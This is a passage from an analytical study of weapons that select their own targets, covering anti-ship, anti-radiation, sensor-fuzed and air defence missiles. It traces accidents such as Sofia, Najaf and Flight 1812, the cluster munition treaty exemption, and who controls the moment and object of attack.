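The Navy later returned to long-range anti-ship missiles. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin builds, is meant to search a crowded sea and still hit the right ship. Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a company video in which LRASM steers around unexpected threats, looks for an enemy fleet, identifies one ship in it to attack and plans its final approach. It does all this without contact with a person, though it may exchange information with other missiles. The Pentagon classifies LRASM as semi-autonomous, a label that Gubrud disputes.

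Gubrud also explains how such a missile would recognise a ship. An antenna collects radar signals and a lens focuses infrared light on a sensor. A computer scores how well the results match stored descriptions, and the missile attacks if the score passes a threshold. Designers can set the threshold high, but if they demanded complete certainty, the missile would never attack.

The threshold matters because a small error rate adds up when there are many ships. Suppose seven merchant ships are in the search area, as in the busiest case in the table, and the missile wrongly accepts 2% of the merchant ships it examines. The chance that it accepts at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. A seeker with no preference would hit a merchant ship 86% of the time, so even an imperfect description makes a large difference. A stricter threshold that accepts only 0.5% of merchant ships lowers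 the chance to about 3%, but it also makes the missile reject more warships.

That calculation treats each ship as a separate test, but errors at sea are unlikely to be so independent. Rain or haze can degrade every reading at once, and a merchant ship that resembles the target may pass the test every time. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that automatic target recognition has existed since the 1970s but that its performance still drops quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. An enemy can also make other ships fit the target's description, as Woodward did in 1982 when he had two merchant ships pose as carriers. An enemy has more reason to try such tricks against a missile that relies on a carrier's appearance.

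Exocet and Harpoon crews protected other ships mainly by keeping the missile's search area small. LRASM can search more widely because it is supposed to reject ships that don't match its target description. The safety of a passing liner therefore depends more on the people who wrote that description and set the threshold for a match. They may do that job better than a hurried crew with an old radar report, but outsiders can't check because the missile's error rate is not public.

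Even less is public about the Tomahawk's return to the anti-ship role. The US Navy set out to modify the Block IV Tomahawk to attack moving ships. As with the older anti-ship version, it is uncertain what the missile will find at the end of a long flight. The Navy has said little about how the seeker distinguishes one ship from another, so it is hard to judge whether the new version overcomes the doubts about the old one, or whether the Navy has become more willing to accept them now that it again faces a large rival fleet.

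Older missiles remain in service alongside the new ones. *RNZAF P-8A Poseidon launches Harpoon missiles* (Kadidal, 2026) reports that a New Zealand patrol aircraft fired Harpoons for the first time on 27 June 2026, and that both missiles hit a decommissioned US ship near the Mariana Islands. As in the Jagvivek case, a missile can easily find a hulk on a test range as long as people keep other ships away from it.

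## Anti-radiation weapons, from Shrike to Harpy

An anti-radiation weapon homes on a radar's transmissions, which the radar's operators can stop at any time, unlike the echo that an anti-ship missile follows. Air defence crews kept finding better ways to defend themselves by shutting down their radars, and engineers responded with weapons that gave the people who launched them less control over the timing of an attack.

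US forces needed such a weapon in Vietnam, where North Vietnamese crews used radar to guide Soviet-made missiles to American aircraft. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* puts US losses to surface-to-air missiles there at more than 200 aircraft. The US responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which one aircraft drew a missile battery's attention so that others could attack it.

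### Shrike, HARM and firing first

US aircraft carried Shrike from the mid-1960s. Its passive seeker covered only one band of radar frequencies, so ground crews had to fit the right seeker before take-off. The aircrew chose which transmitting radar to attack and when, and the pilot pointed the aircraft at it and fired. The radar's operators could make the missile lose its target by switching the radar off. But the radar couldn't guide missiles while it was off, so a Shrike could protect an aircraft without hitting anything.

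Later missiles had a memory, a simple one in the Standard ARM of 1968 and a better one in HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile), which entered service in the 1980s. While the radar transmits, the missile estimates where the signal is coming from. If the signal stops, the missile continues towards that point, so switching off the radar no longer reliably cancels the attack. HARM is also faster than Shrike, which gives operators less time to react.

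Memory works best when the radar shuts down late in the missile's flight. A missile whose course is off by one degree when the signal stops will miss by about 35 metres if the radar is 2 kilometres away. At 10 kilometres, it will miss by about 175 metres, and the radar will probably survive.

Yugoslav crews exploited this in 1999, when NATO bombed their country for 78 days. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study by Benjamin Lambeth of the US research institute RAND, cites a US Marine commander's report that Serb operators transmitted for 20 seconds at a time and then shut down to avoid a HARM. A missile flying at 1,200 kilometres an hour covers less than 7 kilometres in 20 seconds, so one fired from 30 kilometres away would have to fly most of the distance without a signal. The Serbs also linked their radars by buried cable, so radars in the north could track NATO aircraft and pass the data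 to missile and gun crews in the south. A HARM then had no radar near those crews to home on.

Reacting to a radar was often too slow as well. One report Lambeth cites found that by the time an F-16 crew had detected an imminent launch and fired a HARM, the Serb missile would already have reached the aircraft they were trying to protect. Well over half of NATO's HARM shots were therefore pre-emptive, meaning that the crew fired before the radar had appeared. The crew chooses a window of a few minutes and a place where they expect a radar, and the missile attacks only if a radar transmits during that window.

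NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs, including 389 at the radars of SA-6 mobile missile batteries. By the final week of the campaign, NATO had confirmed destroying only three of about 25 known SA-6 batteries. Yet Yugoslav crews fired more than 800 missiles of all types and shot down only two aircraft. They launched most of the larger missiles without radar guidance. Lambeth credits jamming, towed decoys and evasive tactics for the low losses, but fear of HARM was one reason the radars stayed off.

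NATO also had a way to attack these batteries that left more of the targeting decisions to people. When intelligence allowed, commanders preferred to destroy a battery with laser-guided bombs, cluster bombs or a rocket-powered bomb that an airman steered by video. Aircraft waited near refuelling tankers over the Adriatic until somebody found a target. Headquarters had to approve attacks on batteries that appeared only briefly, and by Lambeth's account NATO missed many opportunities because of the delay. This strengthened the case for a weapon that was already overhead when a radar came on.

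### ALARM, Harpy and waiting overhead

Britain's ALARM (Air-Launched Anti-Radiation Missile), which the Royal Air Force first used in the 1991 Gulf War, was designed to attack radars whose operators switched them off until a missile had gone past. In one mode it climbed to about 12 kilometres, and if it detected no radar, it opened a parachute and drifted down for several minutes with its seeker still on. If a radar began transmitting in that time, the missile released the parachute and dived at it.

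A weapon that could stay in the area for only several minutes was not enough against crews who were prepared to keep their radars off for much longer. Iraqi radar transmissions had fallen by about 95% by the sixth day of the Gulf War. A weapon that could stay for hours would force such crews to keep their radars off or risk losing them.

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from about the same period, launches from a canister on a truck or ship. It patrols until it detects a radar that fits its programmed description, then dives into it. The people who launch it choose the area and the types of radar, but not the particular radar it hits.

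Scharre and Horowitz calculate that a HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and a Harpy for at least 2.7 hours, 36 times as long. Palladyne AI's vendor page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, now advertises missions of up to nine hours. To keep a HARM in the air throughout a 20-minute bombing raid, crews would have to fire at least five, one after another. A single Harpy could cover the raid and still have more than two hours of flight time left.

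The extra time also raises the risk of hitting the wrong radar. Suppose that radars that fit the target description, but that the force wouldn't want to attack, come on in the search area at random times, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one comes on during a search of *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That is about 0.7% for a HARM's whole flight and about 24% for a 2.7-hour Harpy patrol. The real gap would be wider, because a Harpy also searches a larger area.

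| Weapon | What it was meant to overcome | What the people launching it choose | Who settles the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrike | Radars guiding missiles at aircraft | One radar that is already transmitting | The aircrew |
| HARM, fired in reaction | Operators switching off while the missile is in flight | One radar that is already transmitting | The aircrew |
| HARM, fired pre-emptively | Short transmissions | A suspected site and a few minutes | The radar's operators, by switching on |
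| ALARM under its parachute | Operators staying off until the missile has passed | A suspected site and several more minutes | The radar's operators, by switching on |
| Harpy | Long silences and radars that move | An area, the types of radar and a period of hours | The radar's operators, by switching on |

In the last three rows, the enemy partly decides when the attack happens. The weapon applies a fixed rule, and the attack begins when a radar crew does something that triggers it. The crew can stay safe by keeping its radar silent, which also benefits the attacking force, because a silent radar can't guide missiles at the attackers' aircraft. The rule is dangerous for anyone else in the area with a similar radar, because they may not know that a weapon is overhead.

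### What a radar signal reveals

A radar's own signal narrows down the target much more than propeller noise or a radar echo, which any ship can produce. Military radars differ in frequency, pulse length and spacing, and how their beams sweep the sky. The fire-control radar of a missile battery, which tracks an aircraft so that a missile can hit it, is especially distinctive, and when it transmits, the battery may well be preparing an attack. Buses and houses emit nothing like this signal, so a weapon that searches for it over land is unlikely to mistake an ordinary civilian object for its target.

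Early-warning radars, which search for distant aircraft, are harder to tell apart from civilian radars because they do much the same job as air traffic control radars and can use similar frequencies. NATO fired 125 of its HARMs at early-warning radars in 1999.

Even a perfect match shows only what type of radar is transmitting, not who owns it. Bulgaria and Yugoslavia both had Soviet-made SA-3 and SA-6 batteries in 1999, so a weapon searching for those radars could have found them on either side of the border.

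The signal also carries no information about the radar's surroundings. Michael Horowitz, who helped oversee the rewriting of the US directive on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody supervises or controls such a missile after launch, and that the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital. A crew can rule this out if it has looked at the site beforehand, but a planner who sends a Harpy to search for mobile radars doesn't yet know which sites to inspect.

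### USS Worden, Sofia and Najaf

In April 1972, Shrikes from US aircraft struck the warship USS Worden off North Vietnam. Shrike could not distinguish an American radar from a North Vietnamese one if both transmitted in its seeker's band, and it had no equivalent of the depth limit that kept the wartime Fido torpedo away from surface ships. The fleet's safety depended on aircrews knowing where its ships were and not firing towards them. The seeker's design does not explain why crews launched the missiles in the Worden's direction.

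On 28 April 1999, a HARM destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, but hurt nobody. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* (1999), NATO said that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to one of its aircraft, that the pilot had fired in self-defence, and that the missile had strayed after the radar was turned off. Castle (1999), in *War in The Balkans*, gives a similar account of what the authorities believed. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* suspected, without proof, that the Yugoslavs had set a trap by provoking a shot near the border and then deliberately switching off the radar.

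If NATO's explanation is right, the missile's memory should have guided it to the radar's last known position, on the Yugoslav side of the border, but it came down 30 to 40 miles inside Bulgaria. A passive seeker measures a signal's direction much better than its distance, so the signal may have stopped before the seeker could measure how far away the radar was, leaving the missile to continue in roughly the same direction until it fell. If so, everything within range along the line of fire was in some danger. A pilot with time to plan could avoid firing towards a neutral country, but one defending against an imminent launch might have only seconds and no choice of direction.

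NATO promised to review the incident and consider how to prevent others. Bulgaria's government proposed an air corridor for NATO along its western border, offered to mark the border with lights and asked for radar equipment that could identify aircraft. By June, according to Hansard (1999), six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria, and NATO had admitted that five came from its aircraft. The British government told Parliament that NATO and Bulgaria were working to avoid further incidents, but it announced no new restriction on HARM.

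In the third accident, on 24 March 2003 during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired a HARM at a US Patriot air defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf and damaged its radar. US Central Command said the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

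The pilot had good reason to fear Patriots, since one had shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew the day before. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes Lambeth's account of how aircrews reacted when Patriot radars locked on to them. They dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called control aircraft to ask that the battery break its lock. These calls gave people a chance to correct a mistake, but they took time that a pilot might not have.

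StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. This is a weak source for an important detail. If it is correct, nobody at the battery was deciding which aircraft to track, and the F-16 pilot was the only person who could have prevented the accident. The pilot had a warning that a radar had locked on, and the missile, once fired, would home on an American radar just as it would on an enemy's.

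Central Command said that it was investigating "to identify procedural changes" that would protect both aircrews and Patriot crews. It was reasonable to look for a remedy in how the two forces worked together, because restricting HARMs to known enemy radar types would not have solved the general problem of allies and enemies using the same equipment. But relying on procedures left the safety of friendly radars dependent on people sharing information quickly during a battle.

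### Why Harpy is controversial and HARM is not

HARM has never attracted much debate about machines choosing targets. The Los Angeles Times reported the Sofia accident as one of several that raised concerns about the accuracy of NATO's bombing. Horowitz describes radar-homing missiles as part of a status quo dating from the 1980s, and says people generally see such weapons as an improvement on the area bombing of the Second World War.

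By contrast, Scharre (2014), in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, names Harpy as one of only two fully autonomous weapons then existing. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Palladyne AI uses "fully autonomous" as a selling point. Brookings compares loitering munitions of this kind to an airborne mine because they attack anything with the right characteristics, although a mine can remain dangerous for far longer.

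Harpy existed long before it was widely called an autonomous weapon. Israel sold Harpys to China in 1994 for around $55 million, according to Wikipedia's *IAI Harpy*. When the weapons went back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004, the US objected to China acquiring advanced military technology, not to a weapon selecting its own targets. The debate over Harpy's autonomy has been mainly among analysts, campaigners and diplomats since governments began discussing autonomous weapons in the 2010s.

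During the Kosovo campaign, crews fired most of their HARMs before a radar had appeared, and a shot that hit nothing could still be useful if it kept a radar off while the bombers passed. This weakens Scharre and Horowitz's argument that a homing missile such as HARM, unlike a loitering munition, is wasted without a known target. The crews usually had a particular site in mind, so they had more say over the target than someone launching a Harpy, but they might not know whether a mobile battery was still there. A pre-emptive HARM differs from a Harpy largely in how long it searches and how much area it covers. That difference is still large, since a Harpy can fly 36 times as long.

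*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) proposes legally binding controls on how long such weapons can operate and over what area, and would keep those that work autonomously out of populated areas. It argues that decades of building sensor-based targeting into weapons have set precedents for how little human control is acceptable, and that governments have not openly acknowledged or examined these precedents. The move from Shrike to pre-emptive HARM shots fits that description fairly well, because each change addressed a practical problem and aircrews lost some control over timing without much public discussion.

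Harpy is less certain evidence because, according to Bode and Watts, it is unclear whether any armed force has fielded such a weapon in its autonomous mode. The US developed its own loitering anti-radar weapon, Tacit Rainbow, but never deployed it. Scharre finds it curious that so few countries have built anything like Harpy, since the technology is old and fairly simple.

Scharre's explanation is that armed forces prefer to stay in contact with their weapons. A person who can see the target is less likely to kill friendly troops or civilians, or to waste an expensive munition. In Harop, Israel's next version, a person selects the target again. The later Mini Harpy has both a camera and a radar-homing seeker. Lappin, in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, describes the camera guidance as keeping a person in the loop, but the manufacturer's brochure, *Mini Harpy* (IAI, 2025),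 also advertises automatic search and attack.

A person can choose the target only while the link to the weapon works, and an enemy with air defence radars may well have jammers too. Scharre writes that commanders who can't rely on the link can either restrict the weapon to fixed targets selected in advance or let it search for its own. The first option keeps the decision with people but is little use against a radar on a truck, which may have driven away before the weapon arrives.

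## Anti-armour weapons: sensor-fuzed submunitions and Brimstone

A tank emits no radar signal for a missile to follow, so a weapon that finds tanks by itself must recognise their heat, shape or radar echo. NATO wanted such weapons in the 1980s because its planners expected Warsaw Pact armour to outnumber their own. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* describes the aim as killing hundreds of armoured vehicles an hour, far more than crews could pick out one at a time.

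Engineers tried bombs and shells that release several small warheads (submunitions), each with its own sensor, and missiles that search an area for tanks. Britain considered both types for the same job and chose a missile, Brimstone. Britain later gave Brimstone's crews a way to choose the target themselves, while a treaty that banned most cluster weapons exempted some whose submunitions find their own targets.

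### Warheads that look down for a vehicle

The CBU-97 is an American bomb that opens in the air, and the CBU-105 is the same bomb with a kit that corrects for wind. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*, the bomb holds ten canisters, each with four disc-shaped warheads known as skeets. Each skeet has a laser that measures the shape of what is below it and an infrared sensor that detects heat. If the readings fit a vehicle, the skeet explodes and drives a jet of metal down into it. Otherwise, it explodes at a preset time, which is meant to leave no live warhead on the ground but could still injure somebody underneath.

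The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that release two submunitions each. SMArt's submunitions descend under a parachute, and those of BONUS descend on small wings. Both kinds spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground. If they detect a vehicle, they fire down at it. Engineers call these weapons sensor-fuzed because a sensor reading sets off the warhead.

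The aircrew or gunners choose the place and time of the attack, but the sensors determine which vehicles the submunitions hit. Nobody can call off the attack after release. The submunitions search only while they fall, whereas a Harpy can search for hours. This keeps the acquisition basket small, but the target description is broad. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists tanks, armoured personnel carriers and "other self-propelled targets", which could include a truck with a warm engine. The sensors also can't distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones.

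### Iraq and Yemen

The CBU-105 was first used in combat on 1 April 2003, in Iraq. B-52 bombers dropped six on a tank column heading towards coalition troops, according to a US Central Command statement in AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003). *Hockey Pucks of Death* (2003) reports that the bombs destroyed the armour. Six bombs carry 240 skeets, so there may have been many more warheads than vehicles.

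The column was close to an ideal target. The US already knew it was made up of enemy tanks, and few civilians would choose to drive among them. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how the sensors would perform on a road with mixed traffic. US forces have used the weapon in combat only once since, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The evidence on duds, the warheads that fail to explode, is less favourable. Duds from older cluster weapons had caused much of the harm in Iraq. Human Rights Watch documented hundreds of casualties from cluster munitions there and reported that duds had killed both coalition troops and civilians. The US later adopted a standard that allowed no more than 1% of submunitions to fail. According to official guidance from 2011, quoted by Human Rights Watch, the CBU-97 and CBU-105 were the only American cluster weapons that met it. US policy also barred foreign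 buyers from using exported cluster munitions where civilians were known to be present. The manufacturer, Textron, advertised that its skeets would leave "a clean battlefield", according to Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians*.

In February 2016 Human Rights Watch published photographs from separate attacks in Yemen that showed canisters on the ground with skeets that had neither separated from them nor destroyed themselves. The photographs can't show whether a further safety feature, meant to make an unexploded skeet harmless, had worked. Human Rights Watch also reported that the weapon had harmed civilians in at least two attacks.

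The photographs also affect how to read a 1% failure rate. If each skeet fails independently, the chance that a bomb leaves at least one dud is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If whole canisters fail, and 1% of them do, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, but each failure leaves four warheads in one place. The average number of duds is the same in both cases, so it understates the danger to a family that finds a failed canister in a field.

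### Five conditions for escaping the ban

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) leaves a weapon out of the definition if it meets all of five conditions. The wording is in the text that the Parliament of Australia publishes and in Rheinmetall's *Convention on cluster munitions*, which the German arms company that co-produces SMArt 155 has posted on its own site:

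1. the weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
2. each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
3. each is designed to detect and engage "a single target object";
4. each has an electronic mechanism for destroying itself;
5. each has an electronic feature for deactivating itself.

SMArt 155 and BONUS qualify. The CBU-97 does not, even though its skeets look for single vehicles and have both safety features. The first condition requires fewer than ten submunitions, and the CBU-97 has 40 if one counts the skeets or ten if one counts the canisters. The US never joined the treaty, so it could keep using and exporting the bomb.

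The first two conditions limit how many explosives one weapon can scatter. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) gives the example of the Ogre, a French artillery shell that held 63 bomblets of 244 grams each and spread them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. Their total weight, about 15 kilograms, would allow only three submunitions of just over four kilograms. But the treaty doesn't limit how many shells a battery may fire. Twenty BONUS shells release 40 submunitions, as many as one CBU-97, and would leave as many duds at the same failure rate.

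The third condition requires a submunition to find its own target but sets no standard for how well. A submunition that detects one object and attacks it meets the condition even if it often mistakes trucks for tanks. The general laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians, but they apply to the people who fire the shell, and the condition gives those people no figure by which to judge the sensor.

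### How the clause came about

The negotiations began when 46 governments promised in Oslo in February 2007 to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Older cluster weapons harmed civilians by hitting everything in a wide area and by leaving duds. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains that these weapons appealed partly because a crew hunting an elusive enemy could cover the whole area without aiming precisely. A munition that fires at one vehicle and destroys itself if it finds none appeared to address both kinds of harm.

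*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes how other grounds for an exemption lost support. Several governments wanted to keep bomblets that destroy themselves, such as the M85. Researchers then compared Norwegian test data with what Israeli M85s had left behind in southern Lebanon in 2006, and concluded that the self-destruct feature did not make the bomblets acceptable. That left sensor-fuzed weapons with a stronger case for exemption than most other candidates.

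Sensor-fuzed weapons also had influential supporters. France had reviewed its stockpile and decided that most of its cluster munitions were of limited use and that BONUS could partly replace them. Norway, which had started the negotiations, also wanted to exempt BONUS. At a conference in Wellington in February 2008, the Norwegian defence scientist Ove Dullum suggested using weight to distinguish harmful submunitions from others. French officials saw that a weight limit might also exempt their APACHE anti-runway missile, and began talks with Norway. The humanitarian argument for the exemption therefore suited governments that owned or wanted the weapons.

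Don MacKay, the New Zealand diplomat who led the talks on the definition, asked both sides about harm to civilians. Governments that wanted an exemption had to explain why their weapon would not cause such harm, and governments that opposed all exemptions had to identify harm that a weapon with the proposed features had done or would do. This was a reasonable way to test special pleading, but it favoured new weapons. Armed forces had hardly used sensor-fuzed weapons by May 2008, so opponents had few failures to point to, and the photographs from Yemen came years later. Because the test was about harm to civilians, it also gave nobody a reason to object to a weapon on the grounds that a sensor, rather than a person, picked the vehicle.

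MacKay's first draft in Dublin required each submunition to engage a target "within a pre-defined area". The final text omits that phrase. For shells like SMArt 155 this makes little difference, because a falling submunition can't search for long or go far. But the final text would also accept a submunition that flew around looking for a vehicle, if it met the other conditions.

### Objections in Dublin

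Many governments, most of them from developing countries, wanted no exemption for any explosive submunition. Borrie calls them the "teetotallers". They included Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kenya, Jamaica, Mexico, Zambia and Lebanon, which was living with unexploded bomblets. Some were reluctant even to negotiate the wording of a clause they opposed in principle. Those who worked in French or Spanish were at a further disadvantage, because MacKay's sessions generally had no interpreters.

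At an earlier conference in Vienna, the International Committee of the Red Cross had objected to the reasoning behind exemptions. It had described cluster munitions as inaccurate and unreliable, and governments that wanted to keep some of them used this description to argue that accurate and reliable ones should be legal. The Red Cross replied that it had been describing the faults of nearly all existing cluster munitions, not proposing a test for exempting some of them.

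The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, had called for a treaty with no exceptions. In Dublin its negotiators tried to narrow the exemption and supported Norway's weight limit, which the conference added in the second week. Some of the coalition's campaigners accused them of conceding too much. Borrie considers the charge unfounded, and the treaty text supports him on duds, since each added condition ruled out more weapons. But the campaigners who wanted no exceptions were right that any exemption would rest on a manufacturer's account of what its munition was designed to do. The CBU-105 carried too many submunitions to qualify anyway, but its record in Yemen shows how far a weapon's performance can differ from its design.

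### Brimstone's original radar mode

Britain had been looking since 1981 for a weapon to replace the BL755, a cluster bomb that forced crews to fly close to enemy air defences. The 1992 version of its requirement called for a completely autonomous weapon, according to Think Defence. Officials thus asked outright for a weapon that would choose its own targets, rather than arriving at one through a series of upgrades.

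The Royal Air Force chose Brimstone in 1996, mainly because crews could fire it from a safer distance. One rival bid was a dispenser that could hold 16 sensor-fuzed submunitions. Fully loaded, it would have exceeded the ten-submunition limit in the treaty that Britain later joined.

Brimstone entered service in 2005. In its original mode, the crew sets the area to search, the points where the seeker starts and stops searching, and the distance at which the missile destroys itself if it has found no target. The crew may never see the target. The seeker sends out radar waves a few millimetres long, which give a detailed picture, and compares the echoes with stored descriptions of vehicles. Like an Exocet, the missile can pass safely over friendly forces before its seeker switches on.

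Boulanin and Verbruggen compare Brimstone to a loitering munition, because the crew assigns it an area and a type of target. They add that the operator must first judge whether civilians or friendly forces are in the area. In trials on a Californian range in 2005, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets, but the testers controlled what was on the range.

### Why Britain added a laser

Crews soon had little use for Brimstone's ability to pick its own targets. In Iraq and Afghanistan they were fighting insurgents who drove ordinary vehicles among civilians, and the rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact. Defense Media Network says that a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar.

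Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the missile can recognise and reject buses and cars. Both accounts can be right. A missile that accepts only armoured vehicles will ignore the bus, but also the insurgents' pickup. If engineers widened the description to include pickups, the bus might also fit. A vehicle's appearance had been a good guide to whether it was a military target in the Cold War, but it no longer was in Afghanistan, and a more accurate seeker could not have solved that problem.

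In 2007 the defence ministry ordered an urgent modification that added a laser seeker to existing missiles. FlightGlobal reported in June 2008 that the change would reduce the risk of targeting errors by keeping a person involved. The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, flew its first operational sortie over Iraq that December. As with a laser-guided bomb, a person could now pick one vehicle and steer the missile away if a civilian appeared. This gave people back two of the five decisions in a strike, which object to hit and whether to call off the attack.

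The rules of engagement prompted this change, not a mistake in combat, as crews did not fire the radar-guided version in combat until 2011. The US Navy had withdrawn its first anti-ship Tomahawk altogether, but the RAF could keep its missile because the remedy was cheap. Developing the laser version cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile. The manufacturer had suggested a laser-guided Brimstone in 2000, but the ministry did not take up the idea until it was fighting a war in which its crews couldn't use the existing missile.

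The laser also let crews attack more kinds of target. Think Defence quotes an RAF officer who welcomed a missile that could hit people and buildings as well as fast-moving vehicles. The original Brimstone would not have attacked a house. Crews therefore regained the choice of individual target and took on responsibility for kinds of target that the old seeker had excluded.

### Three settings in one missile

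The radar-only mode remained. Crews choose the setting from the cockpit, and the manufacturer's datasheets, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018) and MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025), list the same three:

| Setting | What MBDA recommends it for | Who settles which object the missile hits |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Stationary targets that return little or no radar echo | The person holding the laser |
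| Laser and radar together | Fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings | The person holding the laser, while the radar helps the missile follow the object |
| Radar alone | Several targets at once | The seeker, within the area that the crew set |

The 2018 datasheet describes the operator's involvement as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement", but the missile can work without it. A commander who relaxes the rules can therefore let the seeker choose the target again without buying or modifying anything.

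On 15 September 2011, two RAF Tornados fired 22 Brimstones at armoured vehicles near Sebha, Libya, in the first combat use of radar guidance alone. One aircraft fired 12 in a single salvo. NATO had already located a large group of the regime's armoured vehicles, so the crews knew much more about the area than a crew searching for a pickup in an Afghan town. The RAF had also nearly run out of the laser version at one point in the campaign, which may have made the older radar-only missiles more attractive.

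Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire afterwards. If one missile caused each fire, the fires account for about a third of the missiles. Others may have hit vehicles that did not burn, and the RAF expected to find more damage. The count of burning vehicles doesn't show what every missile hit, whereas with laser guidance somebody would have been watching each one.

### Ukraine

Britain supplied Brimstones to Ukraine in 2022, and video of launches appeared that May. According to Overt Defense's *Brimstone 2 Missiles in Use in Ukraine* (2022), the first were the older Brimstone 1. The War Zone's *Truck-Mounted Brimstone Missile Launcher Emerges In Ukraine* describes launches from trucks, apparently using a rack meant for aircraft. The Open Source Munitions Portal records only ground and sea launches up to May 2024.

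Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, considered the Brimstone 1 the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war at the time. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, he explains that operators assign a grid on the map and the missiles find and attack vehicles inside it, communicating with each other so that two don't attack the same one.

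Britain had thus given Ukraine a missile that British crews had been unable to use in Afghanistan. The missile was better suited to the war in Ukraine. Russian armour crossing open country was much closer to the target its designers had in mind, and a crew that knows where the front line is can set the search area beyond it. But Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so the safety of Ukrainian tank crews depended on whoever set the search area knowing where they were.

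By November 2022 Ukraine also had the Brimstone 2, which can either pick a target from a stored list or follow a laser, according to Forces News' *Brimstone 2*. The Armourers Bench's *British Brimstone 2 Missiles in Use in Ukraine* (2022) traces the laser option to Britain's urgent request for a weapon that would do less damage around the target. Launch videos don't show which setting a crew chose, so it is unclear how often Ukrainian operators used the laser.

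The next British aircraft to carry the missile is Protector, which a crew flies remotely. The defence ministry said in October 2026 that Protector was cleared to use Brimstone 3. MBDA's datasheet lists all three settings for Protector too, so the rules of engagement for each mission will determine whether the crew picks the individual target or only the area to search.

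## Air defence missiles: the 2001 airliner loss and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and they usually see the target only as a symbol on a radar screen. A machine can take over part of the decision at two points. Before launch, a computer on the ground may label a radar contact as an aircraft or a missile, and the crew may have very different orders for each. After launch, the missile's seeker may follow something other than what the crew fired at. In 2001 a Ukrainian missile's seeker homed on an airliner. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their computers had reported incoming missiles.

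### Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 crashed into the Black Sea on its way from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian forces were firing S-200 missiles from Crimea that day in an exercise. In their final statement, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, the investigators concluded that an S-200's warhead hit the aircraft at 11,100 metres, on an international air route. Their initial explanation, according to FlightGlobal, was that the missile had missed a target drone and then homed on the airliner.

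The S-200 homes on the reflection of a ground station's radar beam, and an airliner reflects much more of it than a small drone does. If Flight 1812 was in the beam beyond the drone, a missile that had flown past the drone could easily have picked up the airliner's larger echo, much as the Exocets of 1982 locked onto Atlantic Conveyor after flying through chaff. The missile crew had chosen a legitimate target. In principle they could still have stopped the missile by switching off the beam, but only if somebody noticed in time where it was going.

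The passengers' safety therefore depended on people keeping missiles and air traffic apart, just as the safety of Jagvivek's crew had depended on people clearing the sea off Hawaii. According to Flight International, the investigating commission attributed the crash to "force majeure", a legal term for an event outside anyone's control. That is a strange description of an accident in an exercise, where no enemy was attacking and the organisers could choose when to fire, in which direction and how much airspace to close.

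Ukraine's defence ministry was still denying responsibility on 9 October, according to *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down*, although Russian investigators had found fragments very similar to S-200 parts, and small metal balls in the victims' bodies. On 7 November Ukraine flew another Tu-154 along the same route and used a computer to test how a missile could have hit the airliner. The encyclopedia article *Siberia Airlines Flight 1812* records that Ukraine eventually admitted it might have caused the crash, and that it paid the families $15 million.

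### How Patriot labels a radar contact

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. The system follows each radar contact as a "track" and classifies it. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the classification depends on speed, trajectory, altitude and the reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code.

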